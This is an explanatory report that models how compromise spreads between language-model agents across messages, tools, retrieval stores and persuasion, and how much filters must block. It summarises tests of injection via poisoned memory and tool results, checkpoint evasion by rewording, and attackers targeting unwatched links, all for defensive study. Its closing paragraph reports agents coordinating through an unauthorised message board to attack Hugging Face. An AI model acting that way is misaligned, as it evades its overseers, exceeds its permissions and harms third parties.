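Linking the same two agents through a second channel gives compromise another chance to pass between them, but doesn't give it anyone new to reach. Zhao and colleagues put the chance of transmission through two links at

1 − (1 − T₁)(1 − T₂)

Suppose that there are two layers, that every agent has 4 links in each, and that each link has a 0.3 chance of transmitting. If the layers share no pairs, a newly compromised agent has 8 neighbours, one of which compromised it. The other 7 give R = 7 × 0.3 = 2.1. If the layers share all pairs, the agent has only 4 neighbours, which leaves 3 to compromise. Each is reached by two links, so its chance of being compromised is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, and R = 3 × 0.51 = 1.53.

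R is lower when all pairs are shared, for two reasons. First, both links to the agent that passed on the compromise, instead of only one, cannot spread it further, which leaves 6 links and reduces R to 1.8. Second, both links to each of the other three neighbours transmit with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the second transmission has no effect, which lowers R by another 0.27 to 1.53. The mean-field eigenvalue does not account for either loss and is 8 with or without overlap, so an operator who relies on it will overestimate spread when agents have few neighbours and use several channels with each.

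But in simulations by Zhao and colleagues, varying the overlap of pairs had almost no effect on the threshold or outbreak size. The formula explains most of this. Near the threshold, T is small when agents have many links, so the two links between a shared pair rarely both transmit. For two Poisson layers averaging 6 links, sharing all pairs raises the threshold only from 0.083 to 0.087. In the example with exactly 4 links per layer, it rises from 0.143 to 0.184. Shared pairs therefore matter most in populations where each agent has few neighbours, or where transmission is well above the threshold.

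The calculation assumes that the two links succeed independently. If agents stay compromised for randomly varying times, as in the continuous-time model, both links have little chance to transmit when the sender is cleaned early. The chance that a doubled link transmits is then 0.46 instead of 0.51, and R is 1.38. Differences in susceptibility between agents have the same effect. Agents that resisted once in the *AgentWorm* trials tended to resist again, so a second channel between the same two agents probably adds less than it would if the links were independent. The exception would be a receiver that is wary of one channel but trusts the other.

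### Overlapping relationships in Indian villages

Chandrasekhar, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Multiplexing in Networks and Diffusion*, studied how information spread in 68 villages in Karnataka, India, with about 197 households each. They had survey data on who visited whom, who borrowed kerosene, rice or small sums from whom, who gave whom advice and who helped whom with decisions. In an experiment, either 3 or 5 randomly chosen people in each village were told about a promotion. Anyone who heard about it could register with a free phone call and win cash or a mobile phone. The number of calls, 8.7 per village on average, measured how far the information had spread.

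To measure overlap, the researchers calculated the fraction of the relationship types that each household had with each of its neighbours. They averaged this over the household's neighbours, then over all households in the village. A village scores 1 if all neighbours have every type of relationship with each other. The researchers then compared villages with scores above and below the median.

Starting with better-connected people helped more in villages with less overlap. There, a one-standard-deviation increase in their centrality in the advice network was associated with 0.052 more calls per household, more than the overall average of about 0.044. In villages with more overlap, the same increase was associated with only 0.013 more calls, and the difference between the two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.022). When the starting people had average centrality, villages with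 more overlap also had fewer calls, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.164).

The experiment randomised who received the information first, but not how much a village's relationships overlapped, so the reported effect of overlap is a correlation across 68 villages. Chandrasekhar and colleagues controlled for the average number of links and the number of people informed, but caution that villages with more overlap could differ in other ways. They still report the effect in a revision from October 2025.

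### Needing more than one exposure

Chandrasekhar and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing simple from complex contagion. In simple contagion, one transmission is enough to infect someone, as in the standard SIS and SIR models. In complex contagion, a person needs at least two transmissions in the same period, as may happen with a new technology that people adopt only after several recommendations.

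Take an agent with one message link and one tool link, each with a 0.3 chance of transmitting if the neighbour is compromised. Suppose that each neighbour is compromised with probability 0.1. The chance that the agent becomes compromised depends on whether both links lead to the same neighbour:

| Transmissions needed | Both links to one neighbour | Links to two different neighbours |
|---|---|---|
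| One | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Two | 0.9% | 0.09% |

When one transmission is enough to compromise an agent, contagion spreads better if the agent's two channels lead to different neighbours, because at least one of them is more likely to be compromised. A single neighbour reached through both channels is better for spread when two transmissions are needed, since that neighbour can supply both. Chandrasekhar and colleagues prove that, in a mean-field SIS model, overlap lowers the steady level of simple contagion unless success in one channel makes success in the other much less likely. For complex contagion, overlap helps spread when transmission is weak and hinders it when transmission is strong, because an agent surrounded by compromised neighbours has then probably received one transmission already and needs only one more.

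Their simulations on the village networks agreed. For each village, they combined real layers into two networks, one with more overlap than the other, and removed links at random to keep the averages equal. In simple contagion, the network with more overlap consistently had less spread. When infection required two contacts, it had more spread at low levels of infection and less at high levels.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of overlap on spreading dynamics on multiplex networks*, go further and require a node to have at least one infected neighbour in every layer before it can be infected. A neighbour linked in both layers counts for both. A node that meets this condition is infected at a rate of β times its average number of infected neighbours per layer. When infection is rare, a node is unlikely to have two infected neighbours, so a node that meets the condition almost always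 does so through a neighbour shared by both layers. The threshold is therefore 1/Λ, with Λ calculated from a table of only the shared pairs. If each node has k links per layer and a fraction O of them are shared, the threshold is 1/(kO).

The researchers simulated two random layers of 10,000 nodes with an average of 20 links per node in each. They started some runs with 2% of nodes infected and others with 98%. When all pairs were shared, the starting level made no difference. With fewer shared pairs, there was a range of β/μ in which small outbreaks died out and large ones persisted. Their mean-field equation gives the limits of this range:

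| Fraction of pairs shared (O) | Large outbreaks persist above β/μ of | Small outbreaks grow above β/μ of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.8 | 0.056 | 0.063 |
| 0.5 | 0.059 | 0.100 |
| 0.2 | 0.060 | 0.250 |

When half of the pairs are shared and β/μ = 0.07, an outbreak that begins with fewer than about 3% of nodes infected dies out, while a larger one settles at about 29% infected. In simulations with the same overlap, outbreaks starting from 2% began to grow at β/μ = 0.076 instead of 0.1. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the starting level, which was too high to test the threshold for very small outbreaks. They found the same kind of jump in hub-heavy networks, lattices and two real biological networks.

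For language-model agents, simple contagion is the better default because a single message or file can compromise an agent. A model that requires exposure through both channels would apply if operators required agents to confirm each instruction through a second channel before acting on it. A small outbreak could then grow only through pairs linked in both channels. This check would stop a compromised agent that can send messages but can't write to the shared store. It would do little against an agent that can do both, since that agent could confirm its own instruction.

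### Why shared hubs and shared pairs have different effects

The village results don't contradict the effect of shared hubs, because the overlap score measures how many pairs are linked in both channels. An agent can be a hub in both channels without any such pairs if it messages one group and shares tools with another. In the villages, the households with the most links had less overlap than others. The study also measured how far information spread, not the threshold. Shared hubs lower the threshold but can make outbreaks smaller when transmission is strong.

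The earlier population with 20 links for 10% of agents and 2 for the rest shows both effects together. When both channels have the same hubs but different linked pairs, the threshold for T is 0.046. If the channels also link the same pairs, it rises to 0.049, still well below the 0.070 for independently chosen hubs. At T = 0.3, linking the same pairs reduces the fraction of agents reached from 69% to 62%. The star example had a lower threshold with a shared hub for the same reason, since a doubled link to a hub adds more to the eigenvalue than a link to a different, less central agent.

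The simulations by Wang and colleagues don't conflict with this either. In those simulations, pairs of agents linked on both channels lower the threshold because compromise needs both channels at once, and one compromised agent can supply both only to an agent it is linked to on both. When one channel is enough, a second link between the same two agents mostly repeats an existing chance of compromise. A new tool shared by agents that already message one another therefore adds less risk than one that connects agents with no previous contact, provided the tool is no more likely than a message to compromise its users.

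## What does defending one channel achieve?

Closing a channel ends sustained spread only if the remaining channels combined are below the threshold. An operator can test this by calculating R for the system without that channel's links. Suppose that compromise through any channel affects the whole agent and that the channels' R values add, with 0.5 for messages, 0.9 for a retrieval store and 0.4 for shared tools. Each channel's R is below 1, but their combined R is 1.8. The last column of the table uses the SIR equation for an outbreak that takes hold.

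| Channel closed | R of the remaining channels | Share of agents eventually compromised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 73% |
| Messages | 1.3 | 42% |
| Shared tools | 1.4 | 51% |
| Retrieval store | 0.9 | No large outbreak |

Closing messages or tools makes an outbreak smaller, but only closing the store prevents one. Closing the store leaves R at 0.9, just below the threshold of 1, so each first case still leads to 10 compromised agents on average. If the operator had underestimated the tools' R, and it was 0.55 instead of 0.4, the remaining channels would have a combined R of 1.05 and could sustain compromise without the store.

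### How much a filter must block

Most defences are filters that stop part of a channel's transmission, and epidemiologists have a measure of how much they must block. Roberts and Heesterbeek (2003), in *A new method for estimating the effort required*, introduced a version for control aimed at particular types of host, such as one species among several. Shuai, Heesterbeek and van den Driessche (2013), in *Extending the type reproduction number to infectious disease control*, extended it to control aimed at particular contacts between hosts and called the result the target reproduction number, written R* here.

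R* counts only the transmissions that the filter could block. For a filter on the retrieval store, one agent compromised through the store leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 compromised agents, including itself, through messages and tools alone. Each of these 10 agents compromises an average of 0.9 others through the store, so R* = 10 × 0.9 = 9. To bring R* below 1, the filter must block more than 1 − 1/9, or about 89%, of the store's transmission.

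For channels that add, the general formula is

R* = R(filtered) / (1 − R(unfiltered))

If the unfiltered channels have an R of 1 or more, the chain of transmissions through them never dies out, and R* is undefined. No filter on the chosen channel can then stop the spread, as in the remainder test.

When agents differ, the calculation needs the next-generation matrix K. Let S be the matrix that keeps the entries of K that the filter affects and has 0 everywhere else. R* is then the largest eigenvalue of

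S(I − (K − S))⁻¹

provided that the largest eigenvalue of K − S is below 1. The inverse equals I + (K − S) + (K − S)² + …, which adds up chains with no unfiltered transmissions, one, two and so on. Shuai and colleagues prove that dividing every targeted entry by R* brings the R of the whole system to exactly 1, which is why the filter must block a share of 1 − 1/R*.

| Channels filtered | R of the other channels | R* | Share to block in each filtered channel |
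|---|---|---|---|
| Messages only | 1.3 | undefined | no filter is enough |
| Shared tools only | 1.4 | undefined | no filter is enough |
| Retrieval store only | 0.9 | 9 | 89% |
| Messages and tools | 0.9 | 9 | 89% |
| Store and tools | 0.5 | 2.6 | 62% |
| Messages and store | 0.4 | 2.3 | 57% |
| All three | 0 | 1.8 | 44% |

Shuai and colleagues prove that adding contacts to the target set always lowers the required share when R is above 1. In every row of this example, R has to fall by 0.8. Filtering more channels spreads that reduction over more filters, so each can be weaker. An operator could use an excellent filter on the store alone but would have to install a mediocre one on every channel.

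The share a filter must block is also more sensitive to errors in the estimates when the filter covers only one channel. If messages had an R of 0.55 instead of 0.5, a filter on the store alone would have to block 94% instead of 89%, while a filter on all three channels would have to block 46% instead of 44%.

### Filtering what enters a store or what leaves it

A harmful document can outlast the compromise of the agent that wrote it, so giving documents their own row in the matrix helps. Cholera spreads both directly between people and through water, and Shuai and colleagues' matrix for it likewise has one row for infected people and one for the bacteria in the water.

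Suppose a compromised agent leaves three harmful documents in the store on average, and each document compromises 0.3 agents before someone deletes it, so the store's R is 0.9. The operator could check documents when agents write them or when agents retrieve them. For cholera, the corresponding measures are hygienic disposal of faeces and a supply of safe drinking water, and Shuai and colleagues find that both have the same target reproduction number, R*. Each time a chain of infection passes through the water, it enters once and leaves once, so stopping a given share of either step has the same effect. For the store, R* is 9 at both points, and a filter at either one has to block 89% of the harmful documents that reach it.

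With filters at both points, each needs to block only 67%, because a third of a third is one ninth. This assumes that the two filters' misses are independent. If both use the same detector, a document that passes the first will probably pass the second, and the pair may be little better than one filter.

In the cholera model, bacteria can also multiply in the water. If they multiply faster than they disappear, vaccinating people can't end the infection. A retrieval store would have the same problem if software automatically summarised its documents and saved the summaries back to it. If each harmful document led to one or more others in this way, protecting the agents wouldn't be enough, and the operator would have to clean the store.

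### When compromise seldom changes channel

The results differ if each agent has a separate state in each channel. The table compares the two assumptions for the layers of 30 message links and 10 tool links, with weak coupling (ε = 1) in the per-channel case. A higher β/μ threshold is safer.

| Defence | Threshold, per-channel | Threshold, agent-wide |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.033 | 0.025 |
| Block one third of message transmission | 0.050 | 0.033 |
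| Block two thirds of message transmission | 0.091 | 0.050 |
| Close messages | 0.099 | 0.100 |
| Close shared tools | 0.033 | 0.033 |

With per-channel compromise, closing messages raises the threshold from 1/30 to about 1/10, the tools' own threshold. Closing tools hardly changes it, since Λ̄ falls only from 30.05 to 30.03. With agent-wide compromise, closing tools raises the threshold by a third. An operator who assumes per-channel compromise when it is agent-wide would therefore undervalue defending the tools.

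The assumption also affects how strong a message filter must be. At β/μ = 0.05, messages have an R of 1.5 and tools 0.5. The filter must block 34% of message transmission in the per-channel case and 67% in the agent-wide case. In the per-channel case, blocking more than two thirds has little benefit, because tools then become the dominant layer.

For cases between the two extremes, the target reproduction number can include the relative crossing success s from the model of Min and colleagues. For a filter on channel 1, when channel 2 is below 1,

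R* = R₁ + s²R₁R₂ / (1 − R₂)

The first term counts compromise that stays in channel 1, and the second counts compromise that passes through channel 2 and returns. For messages at 1.5 and tools at 0.5, an operator needs to block 33% of messages at s = 0, 47% at s = 0.5 and 67% at s = 1. An operator who doesn't know s would need to block 67% to be safe.

Another option is to filter content only where it changes channel, for example when an agent copies text from a message into a shared file. If neither channel can sustain compromise alone, the formula of Shuai and colleagues gives

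R* = s²R₁R₂ / ((1 − R₁)(1 − R₂))

Two channels at 0.6 with s = 1 have an R* of 2.25, so a filter on crossings in one direction must block 56% of them, whichever direction the operator chooses. Filters in both directions need to block only a third each. If messages were at 1.5, filtering crossings would fail, because compromise could sustain itself within that channel.

Closing a channel between agents doesn't clear the harmful content that agents have already stored from it. If the coupling is strong and nobody deletes the message history, that history and the agent's tool files can keep compromising each other. At ε = 20, closing the message channel raises the mean-field threshold only from 0.024 to 0.039, compared with 0.1 if the operator also clears the history.

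### When sending has a fixed budget

The calculations so far assume that closing one channel leaves traffic in the others unchanged. Whether this holds depends on what limits how much an agent sends. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) tracks a single false claim through a network of agents and compares two cases. In one, each link carries a fixed amount of exposure. In the other, each sender divides a fixed total among its recipients.

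With a fixed amount per link, more links mean more spread. With a fixed total b per sender, their Theorem 3 gives

R = qb

where q is the probability that an exposure leads a clean agent to adopt the claim. The number of links doesn't appear. If a sender delivers the claim 1.8 times in all and has 10 recipients, each receives it 0.18 times on average. With 30 recipients, each receives it 0.06 times. If q is two thirds, R is 1.2 in both cases. As with agents that send one message per step to a single contact, each sender's shares add up to 1, so the largest eigenvalue is 1 however the network is wired. The theorem requires that every agent has at least one recipient and that all agents are equally susceptible.

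Niu and colleagues ran 21,000 simulations on networks of 32 agents, counting an outbreak when at least seven agents adopted the claim. With a fixed amount per link and q = 1/3, increasing the number of links per agent from 16 to 30 raised R from 0.64 to 1.20 and the chance of an outbreak from 5% to 20%. With a fixed budget and q = 2/3, R stayed at 1.2, but the chance of an outbreak still varied from 16% to 28% across different numbers of links. The theorem therefore describes the threshold but not the exact risk in a small group.

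They also ran an experiment with six copies of xAI's model Grok 4.3 on 36 fictional tasks with two possible answers. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 74% and 90%. The researchers had one agent send its neighbours a false answer with a stated reliability of 80%, and connected the agents in three ways.

| Links per agent | Neighbours that adopted the false answer | Share of exposed neighbours that adopted it |
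|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% |

On 12 of the tasks, the researchers let the answer spread until it stopped. It reached 20% of the other agents when each agent had two links, and 33% when each had four or five.

The experiment doesn't test the fixed-budget theorem, because each link carried the same exposure however many links there were. It is also weak evidence about how easily agents mislead one another. In all 420 decisions, the model followed the stated reliabilities. An agent accepted the false answer only if its own source was rated below 80%, which was true of two of the six sources. The one-third adoption rate and the increase with the number of links therefore both follow from the design.

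Cutting links also makes agents less accurate. Niu and colleagues calculate this effect for agents that take a majority vote over their own answer and those of their neighbours. If each answer is independently right 65% of the time, an agent needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. With an exposure of 0.12 per link, any network of 32 agents that meets this target has an R of at least 1.92q, where q is the share of exposures that lead an agent to adopt the claim. If q is above 52%, no network that meets the target is below the threshold. Answers from copies of one model are unlikely to be independent, so real agents would probably gain less accuracy from each extra link.

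### When traffic moves to another channel

Niu and colleagues study a single channel, so extending their budget argument to several channels is an inference. If an agent has a fixed amount to send, closing one channel may move its traffic to the others. This can happen even if no attacker adapts, because agents that lose a shared store may message one another for the same information.

Let φ be the share of the closed channel's transmission that moves to other channels, reaching clean agents with the same success rate. When the store closes in the three-channel example, R becomes

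0.9 + 0.9φ

This exceeds 1 when φ is above one ninth, so compromise can again sustain itself if just over 11% of the store's transmission moves to messages and tools. If all of it moves, R returns to 1.8, the same as with no defense.

R could even rise if traffic moved to a more effective channel. In the *AgentWorm* trials, shared add-on packages succeeded about 1.5 times as often as text sent directly, so traffic that moved from direct text to packages would contribute about 50% more to R if it reached as many clean agents.

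A replacement channel with few links limits this effect, because repeated contacts with the same agents add less. For example, if agents make 10 message contacts per step over 30 links and 5 tool contacts over 10 links, the activity formula of Cozzo and colleagues gives eigenvalues of 8.6 for messages and 4.1 for tools. If compromise rarely crosses between channels, closing messages should roughly halve the dominant eigenvalue. But if the 10 message contacts move to tools, the tool layer's eigenvalue rises to 7.9, and the reduction is only 8%.

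An operator could estimate φ by comparing traffic on the remaining channels before and after closing one. Limiting each agent's messages and tool calls when closing the channel would keep φ small, but could slow legitimate work.

### Persuasion as a second route

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply a similar model to groups of agents at financial institutions. They distinguish two routes by which a compromised agent can affect another. The technical route is through shared credentials, tools or systems that the first agent can reach. The other is persuasion, where the first agent presents a harmful request as authorised and the second carries it out with its own legitimate permissions.

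They represent each route as a random network. If c is the average number of technical links and q the chance of transmission along each, the technical route has an R of cq. Persuasion likewise has an R of c′p, where c′ is the average number of agents that one agent can address, and p is the chance that each accepts the request. Theorem 2.21 states that spread can take hold when

cq + c′p > 1

The routes' contributions to spread add because the model assumes that an agent compromised through one route is compromised on all of them. In simulations with 4,000 agents, Nagaraj and Lee kept cq at 0.8, so the technical route alone couldn't sustain an outbreak.

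| R from persuasion | Total R | Share of agents reached by a large outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | no large outbreak |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 64% |

An operator who had checked only the technical route would have declared the system safe in all three cases.

If persuaded agents can pass on only persuasion, the threshold is instead reached when the larger of cq and c′p equals 1, so the system with 0.8 and 0.4 would be safe. As in the earlier models, crossing in only one direction doesn't lower the threshold. Nagaraj and Lee expect the additive rule to be more realistic when agents share a workspace, since the harmful action is often writing something that other agents will read. They also recommend it for audits because it gives the higher R.

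Persuasion also weakens segmentation, the division of agents into groups with no links between them. In the model with only a technical route, dividing the population into m equal segments limits an outbreak from one agent to 1/m of the size it would reach in an undivided population. With cq = 2, for example, 16 segments reduce the outbreak from 80% of the population to 5%. An attacker can avoid this limit by starting an outbreak in every segment at once.

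If the operator segments only the technical network and persuasion has an R above 1, the limit no longer holds. By the theorem, a large outbreak then reaches at least the share of agents that persuasion could reach alone, however many segments there are. With c′p = 1.2, a large outbreak reaches at least 31% of agents.

In the same model, segmentation can fail even when c′p is well below 1. Suppose 4,000 agents are in 16 technical segments of 250, cq is 2 and c′p is 0.4. An outbreak in one segment compromises about 200 agents, which persuade about 80 others, all but about 5 of them in other segments. These start new outbreaks, and in the limit of very large segments the total reaches 88% of the population, compared with 5% if the outbreak stayed in one segment. Smaller segments are more effective. The agents compromised by an outbreak in a segment of n agents can persuade at most n × c′p others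 on average, so the system stays below the threshold when this product is below 1. This allows segments of only two agents when c′p is 0.4, but up to 19 when it is 0.05.

The model also gives the cost of several compromises at once when R is below 1. If a share g of agents is compromised at the start, the final share x solves

x = 1 − (1 − g)e^(−Rx)

In the three-channel example, closing the store leaves R at 0.9. If an attacker then compromised 1% of the agents directly, about 7% would eventually be compromised.

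Nagaraj and Lee argue that the two routes need different defences. Isolating tools and protecting credentials reduce cq. Reducing p requires that agents can tell whether an instruction came from their owner or from another agent, and that requests from other agents don't carry the owner's permissions. Restricting which agents can address one another reduces c′. The paper doesn't derive these effects from the model, and it describes all the model's numbers as illustrative. The model also assumes that the technical and persuasion networks are independent, although agents that share tools probably also communicate more.

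### Protecting agents instead of channels

Immunising agents would mean making some of them resistant through every channel. Shuai and colleagues use the next-generation matrix to distinguish this from defending a channel. Making one type of host less susceptible reduces every entry for infections in that type, and making it less infectious reduces every entry for infections it causes. Defending a contact route changes only the entries for that route.

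If all agents have the same number of links, protecting agents at random is equivalent to filtering every channel. In the three-channel example, 44% of agents would need full protection, and equal filters would have to block the same share of transmissions. This changes when some agents have far more links than others. In the earlier population, 10% of agents have 20 links in a channel and the rest have 2. With a 0.1 chance of transmission along each link, we can compare two channels that have the same hubs with two whose hubs are chosen independently.

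| | Same hubs in both channels | Hubs chosen independently |
|---|---|---|
| R with no defence | 2.19 | 1.43 |
| R after closing one channel | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Agents to protect, if chosen at random | 54% | 30% |
| Agents to protect, if chosen among hubs | 5.8% | 6.3% |

Closing either channel entirely fails the remainder test in both cases, while protecting about 6% of agents is enough. When both channels have the same hubs, protecting the hubs removes most of the routes in both. The R* for hubs is 2.39, so 58% of them need protection, and hubs make up 10% of the population, which gives the 6%. *Individual and neighborhood based socioeconomic factors relevant for contact behaviour* also multiplies the share of a group that needs protection by the group's share of the population, to compare strategies aimed at groups of different sizes.

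To choose the right agents, the operator needs to know the links in both channels. If the hubs are independent and the operator protects only agents with many message links, about 90% of those agents need protection, which is 9% of the population. The agents with many tool links would remain exposed.

Roberts and Heesterbeek also use their method to identify reservoirs, the types of host that can sustain an infection without the others. If agents outside the protected group can sustain compromise among themselves, they are a reservoir, and even perfect protection of the group won't end the spread. In the population above, agents with few links in both channels have an R of about 0.14 among themselves when the hubs are shared, so they are not a reservoir.

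Cleaning compromised agents faster also reduces spread through every channel. Since R is proportional to 1/μ, cleaning agents more than 1.8 times as often would bring the three-channel example below the threshold without any filters. This works only if cleaning also removes the documents that compromised agents wrote to the store. Otherwise the store's contribution to R stays near 0.9, and cleaning twice as often reduces R only from 1.8 to 1.35.

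## What have tests and incidents shown about defences that miss a channel?

Filter calculations assume that the operator knows every channel and how much of its transmission each filter blocks. Recent tests have measured what filters block in groups of language-model agents, and in 2026 an audit and a large incident revealed channels that nobody had planned for.

### A filter on messages

*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks messages before the receiving agent acts on them. It represents each agent's role, memory, tools and history as a list of numbers and adds the incoming message to the recipient's list. A neural network then estimates how the message would affect all the agents over several rounds of communication. A second network, trained only on runs without attacks, reconstructs the result. If the reconstruction is unusually poor, SAIGuard blocks the message, or has the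 sender rewrite it if someone altered it on the way.

The researchers tested this on eight agents with three attack instances, connecting the agents as a chain, a tree, a star or at random. The agents ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the four arrangements. XG-Guard, which looks for agents that behave abnormally and isolates them, was the best earlier defence overall.

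| Attack | No defence | XG-Guard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions in the prompt | 19.3% | 9.1% | 8.5% |
| Harmful tool results | 54.1% | 17.5% | 9.6% |
| Poisoned memory | 51.2% | 39.0% | 3.4% |
| Messages altered between agents | 14.0% | 0.5% | 0% |

SAIGuard lowered the average attack success rate from 34.6% to 5.4%. It stopped 93% of the memory attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but only 56% of the prompt attacks. An attacker who can choose the route faces the lowest of these blocking rates rather than the average.

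Shi and colleagues argue that checking agents one at a time can miss an attack. In a pilot with six agents, an attack changed each agent's state by at most 3% but changed the combined state by 52%. The 52% figure depends on how the software combines the states. If it adds or averages them, a change that large is possible only when the agents' normal states largely cancel out. In the memory test, removing the step that estimates the effect on other agents lowered the F1 score, a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, only from 98.7% to 96.0%.

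The method covers only text, so harmful content in images, audio or video could pass. Its network contains only links along which agents send messages. If one agent writes a file and another opens it later, the network has no link between them for that transfer, so the software would probably check the file only if the operator submitted it as a message.

### Removing one checkpoint

*ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) puts checkpoints on six channels in a system where one agent plans, several work on parts of the task and another writes the final answer. The checkpoints cover the user's request, the planner's instructions, tool results, stored memory, the workers' output and the combined answers. Each checkpoint compares every sentence with 20 known attack phrases and blocks text that contains a close match. When the match is weaker, the checkpoint passes on only the first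 two sentences.

The researchers ran 30 questions per condition and counted an attack as successful if a harmless marker appeared in the final answer. They also removed one checkpoint at a time while an attacker placed harmful instructions in the user's request. The table gives the success rates for two small open models.

| Checkpoints in use | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 3% | 10% |
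| All except the user's request | 73% | 77% |
| All except any one of the others | 3% | 10% |
| None | 80% | 77% |

When the user's request went unchecked, the other five checkpoints blocked only two or three of the 30 runs. The harmful instruction had to pass through several of them to reach the final answer, but by then the agents had probably reworded it, so it no longer resembled the listed phrases. An operator therefore can't rely on checks in later channels to make up for one missing at the point of entry. The experiment covered only attacks in the user's request, so it doesn't show what happens when the checkpoint on tool results or memory is missing.

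In tests by Hossain and colleagues, which used a mock tool instead of a live service, the tool checkpoint blocked all 30 harmful tool results with each of five models. There was little to prevent, however, because without any checkpoints four of the models followed none of the instructions in those results and Qwen3-4B followed two. In tests by Shi and colleagues, more than half of the undefended tool attacks succeeded. The two studies used different models, attacks and measures of success, so neither figure is a general success rate for tool channels.

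A low attack success rate may not come from the operator's own defences. None of 90 attacks through tools and memory succeeded against GPT-5 without ChannelGuard, but the content filter of the cloud provider, Microsoft Azure, had stopped 54 of them. An operator who moved to another provider would lose that filter, even though the list of channels would stay the same.

Attackers could also get past the checkpoints by rewording their instructions. With ChannelGuard, 57% to 67% of reworded attacks succeeded, about the same as without it. All six checkpoints use the same phrase list, so wording that gets past one will probably get past the rest. A language-model classifier stopped every reworded attack on the two open models and more than half on GPT-5. But it checked only the user's request, so harmful tool results and memory would have reached the agents unchecked.

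### Watching one fifth of the message links

Checking every message takes time and blocks some legitimate ones. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) ranks the links between agents so that an operator can check only the most important. Its score averages eight measures. Six describe the network, for example whether two agents have any other route between them. The other two measure how much the agents' accuracy falls in runs without attacks when the researchers remove a link or replace its messages with filler.

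In the main tests, five or more agents handled customer-service tasks such as deciding whether to approve a refund. The researchers had a language model rewrite the messages on a chosen link with plausible but false information. An attack succeeded if it turned a correct decision into a wrong one. The most damaging 20% of links accounted for 59% of the successful attacks.

The researchers then added a detector that checks whether a message's claims agree with the receiver's other evidence and, if they don't, replaces the message with a neutral placeholder.

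| Links watched | Attacks prevented | Accuracy without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth, chosen at random | 14.0% | 97.4% |
| One fifth, ranked highest | 32.2% | 93.3% |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% |

Watching the top-ranked fifth of links worked almost as well as watching every link. But even full coverage prevented only about a third of attacks, so most of the remaining risk came from the detector's failures, not from the unwatched links. If a filter with that success rate blocked 34% of transmission in every channel, the combined R in the three-channel example would fall only from 1.8 to 1.19.

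Attackers who know which links are protected can target the others. In one test, the defender protected two links and the attacker corrupted three. An attacker who knew the ranking of the links but not which ones the defender had protected succeeded in 7% to 20% of cases, depending on the network. An attacker who knew both corrupted the best unprotected links and succeeded in up to 97% of cases. In three sparse networks, this informed attacker succeeded 58% of the time on average when the defender protected the two top-ranked links, and 48% when the defender chose two at random from the top four before each run.

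The links that did the most damage were often the hardest for an outsider to reach. Attacks that corrupted messages from internal agents, such as a supervisor, succeeded about 70% of the time in a ring network, compared with 5% to 18% for messages from agents that dealt with customers or read customer records. Attacks succeeded more often through the agents that read records than through those that dealt with customers. Li and colleagues explain that the other agents treated database reports as facts but were more sceptical of what customers had written.

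The ranking helped most when each agent held information that the others lacked. It made less difference when agents wrote software from a shared specification or debated the same question, because those agents could check a false message against what they already knew. The ranking does not cover tool results or memory retrieval, which Li and colleagues say need their own defences. An operator who used only this method would leave those channels and four fifths of the message links open.

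### Why attack success is not a reproduction number

The three tests measure how often an attack changes the outcome of a run, and a network where attacks succeed less often can still have a higher R. In the customer-service tests, attacks succeeded about 35% of the time when five agents formed a one-way chain, and about 10% when every agent could message every other. But the one-way chain has Λ = 0, so compromise can't sustain itself there, while the fully connected network has Λ = 4. The fully connected network made it easier for agents to correct a false claim, but it would also give self-copying content more routes to spread.

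An attack can also have a low success rate per run when R is high. Suppose content has to pass through four agents in a row to affect the final answer, and each takes it up and passes it on with probability 0.5. The attack then succeeds in about 6% of runs. If each compromised agent sent the same content to three others, R would be 1.5.

Small samples add to the problem. If none of 30 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as 9.5% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). If that were also the chance that a reader takes up the content, a compromised agent with 11 readers could have an R above 1. Estimating R requires tracing content from agent to agent, as the experiments on shared files and long message chains did.

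### Channels that nobody listed

The remainder test adds up the channels an operator knows about, so it can miss unidentified ones. Wu and colleagues looked for such channels in systems that test agents on tasks. They examined 14 deployment cases from 15 public code repositories, covering agents that write code, use terminals and browsers, operate desktops and phones, or call business software. These systems run many agents in parallel on separate tasks, and nobody intends the runs to communicate.

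The researchers read the default settings and published launch instructions, and checked selected boundaries with five small experiments, including the mini-SWE-agent transfer. The table shows the cases most relevant to spread between agents.

| Deployment | What separated the runs | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Separate containers on one default network | Three markers passed between runs |
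| Harbor | A separate network for each project | A request from one run to another timed out |
| Inspect | No network access in its generated settings | The source code showed the boundary |
| SWE-bench Pro scoring | Different file names in a shared workspace | One attempt could overwrite another's files |
| WebArena through BrowserGym | Separate browser sessions, but the same websites and accounts | A possible path, with no confirmed transfer |
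| τ-bench (retail) | Fresh data for each trial | Two trials had independent data |

Several of the deployments were therefore properly isolated. In the mini-SWE-agent test, the researchers gave the receiving container the sender's address, which an agent would otherwise have to find for itself. They also chose which deployments to examine, so the findings can't show how common such paths are.

An agent could leave text on the shared websites that a later run reads, which would link the two runs even if they never overlap in time. Wu and colleagues recommend writing a fresh marker in one run and checking whether any other run can read it, including runs that start later. This would find a path without relying on the operator's list of channels, but only where the operator thinks to look.

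In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had assigned to separate tasks used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which found roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 agents taking part in the attack.

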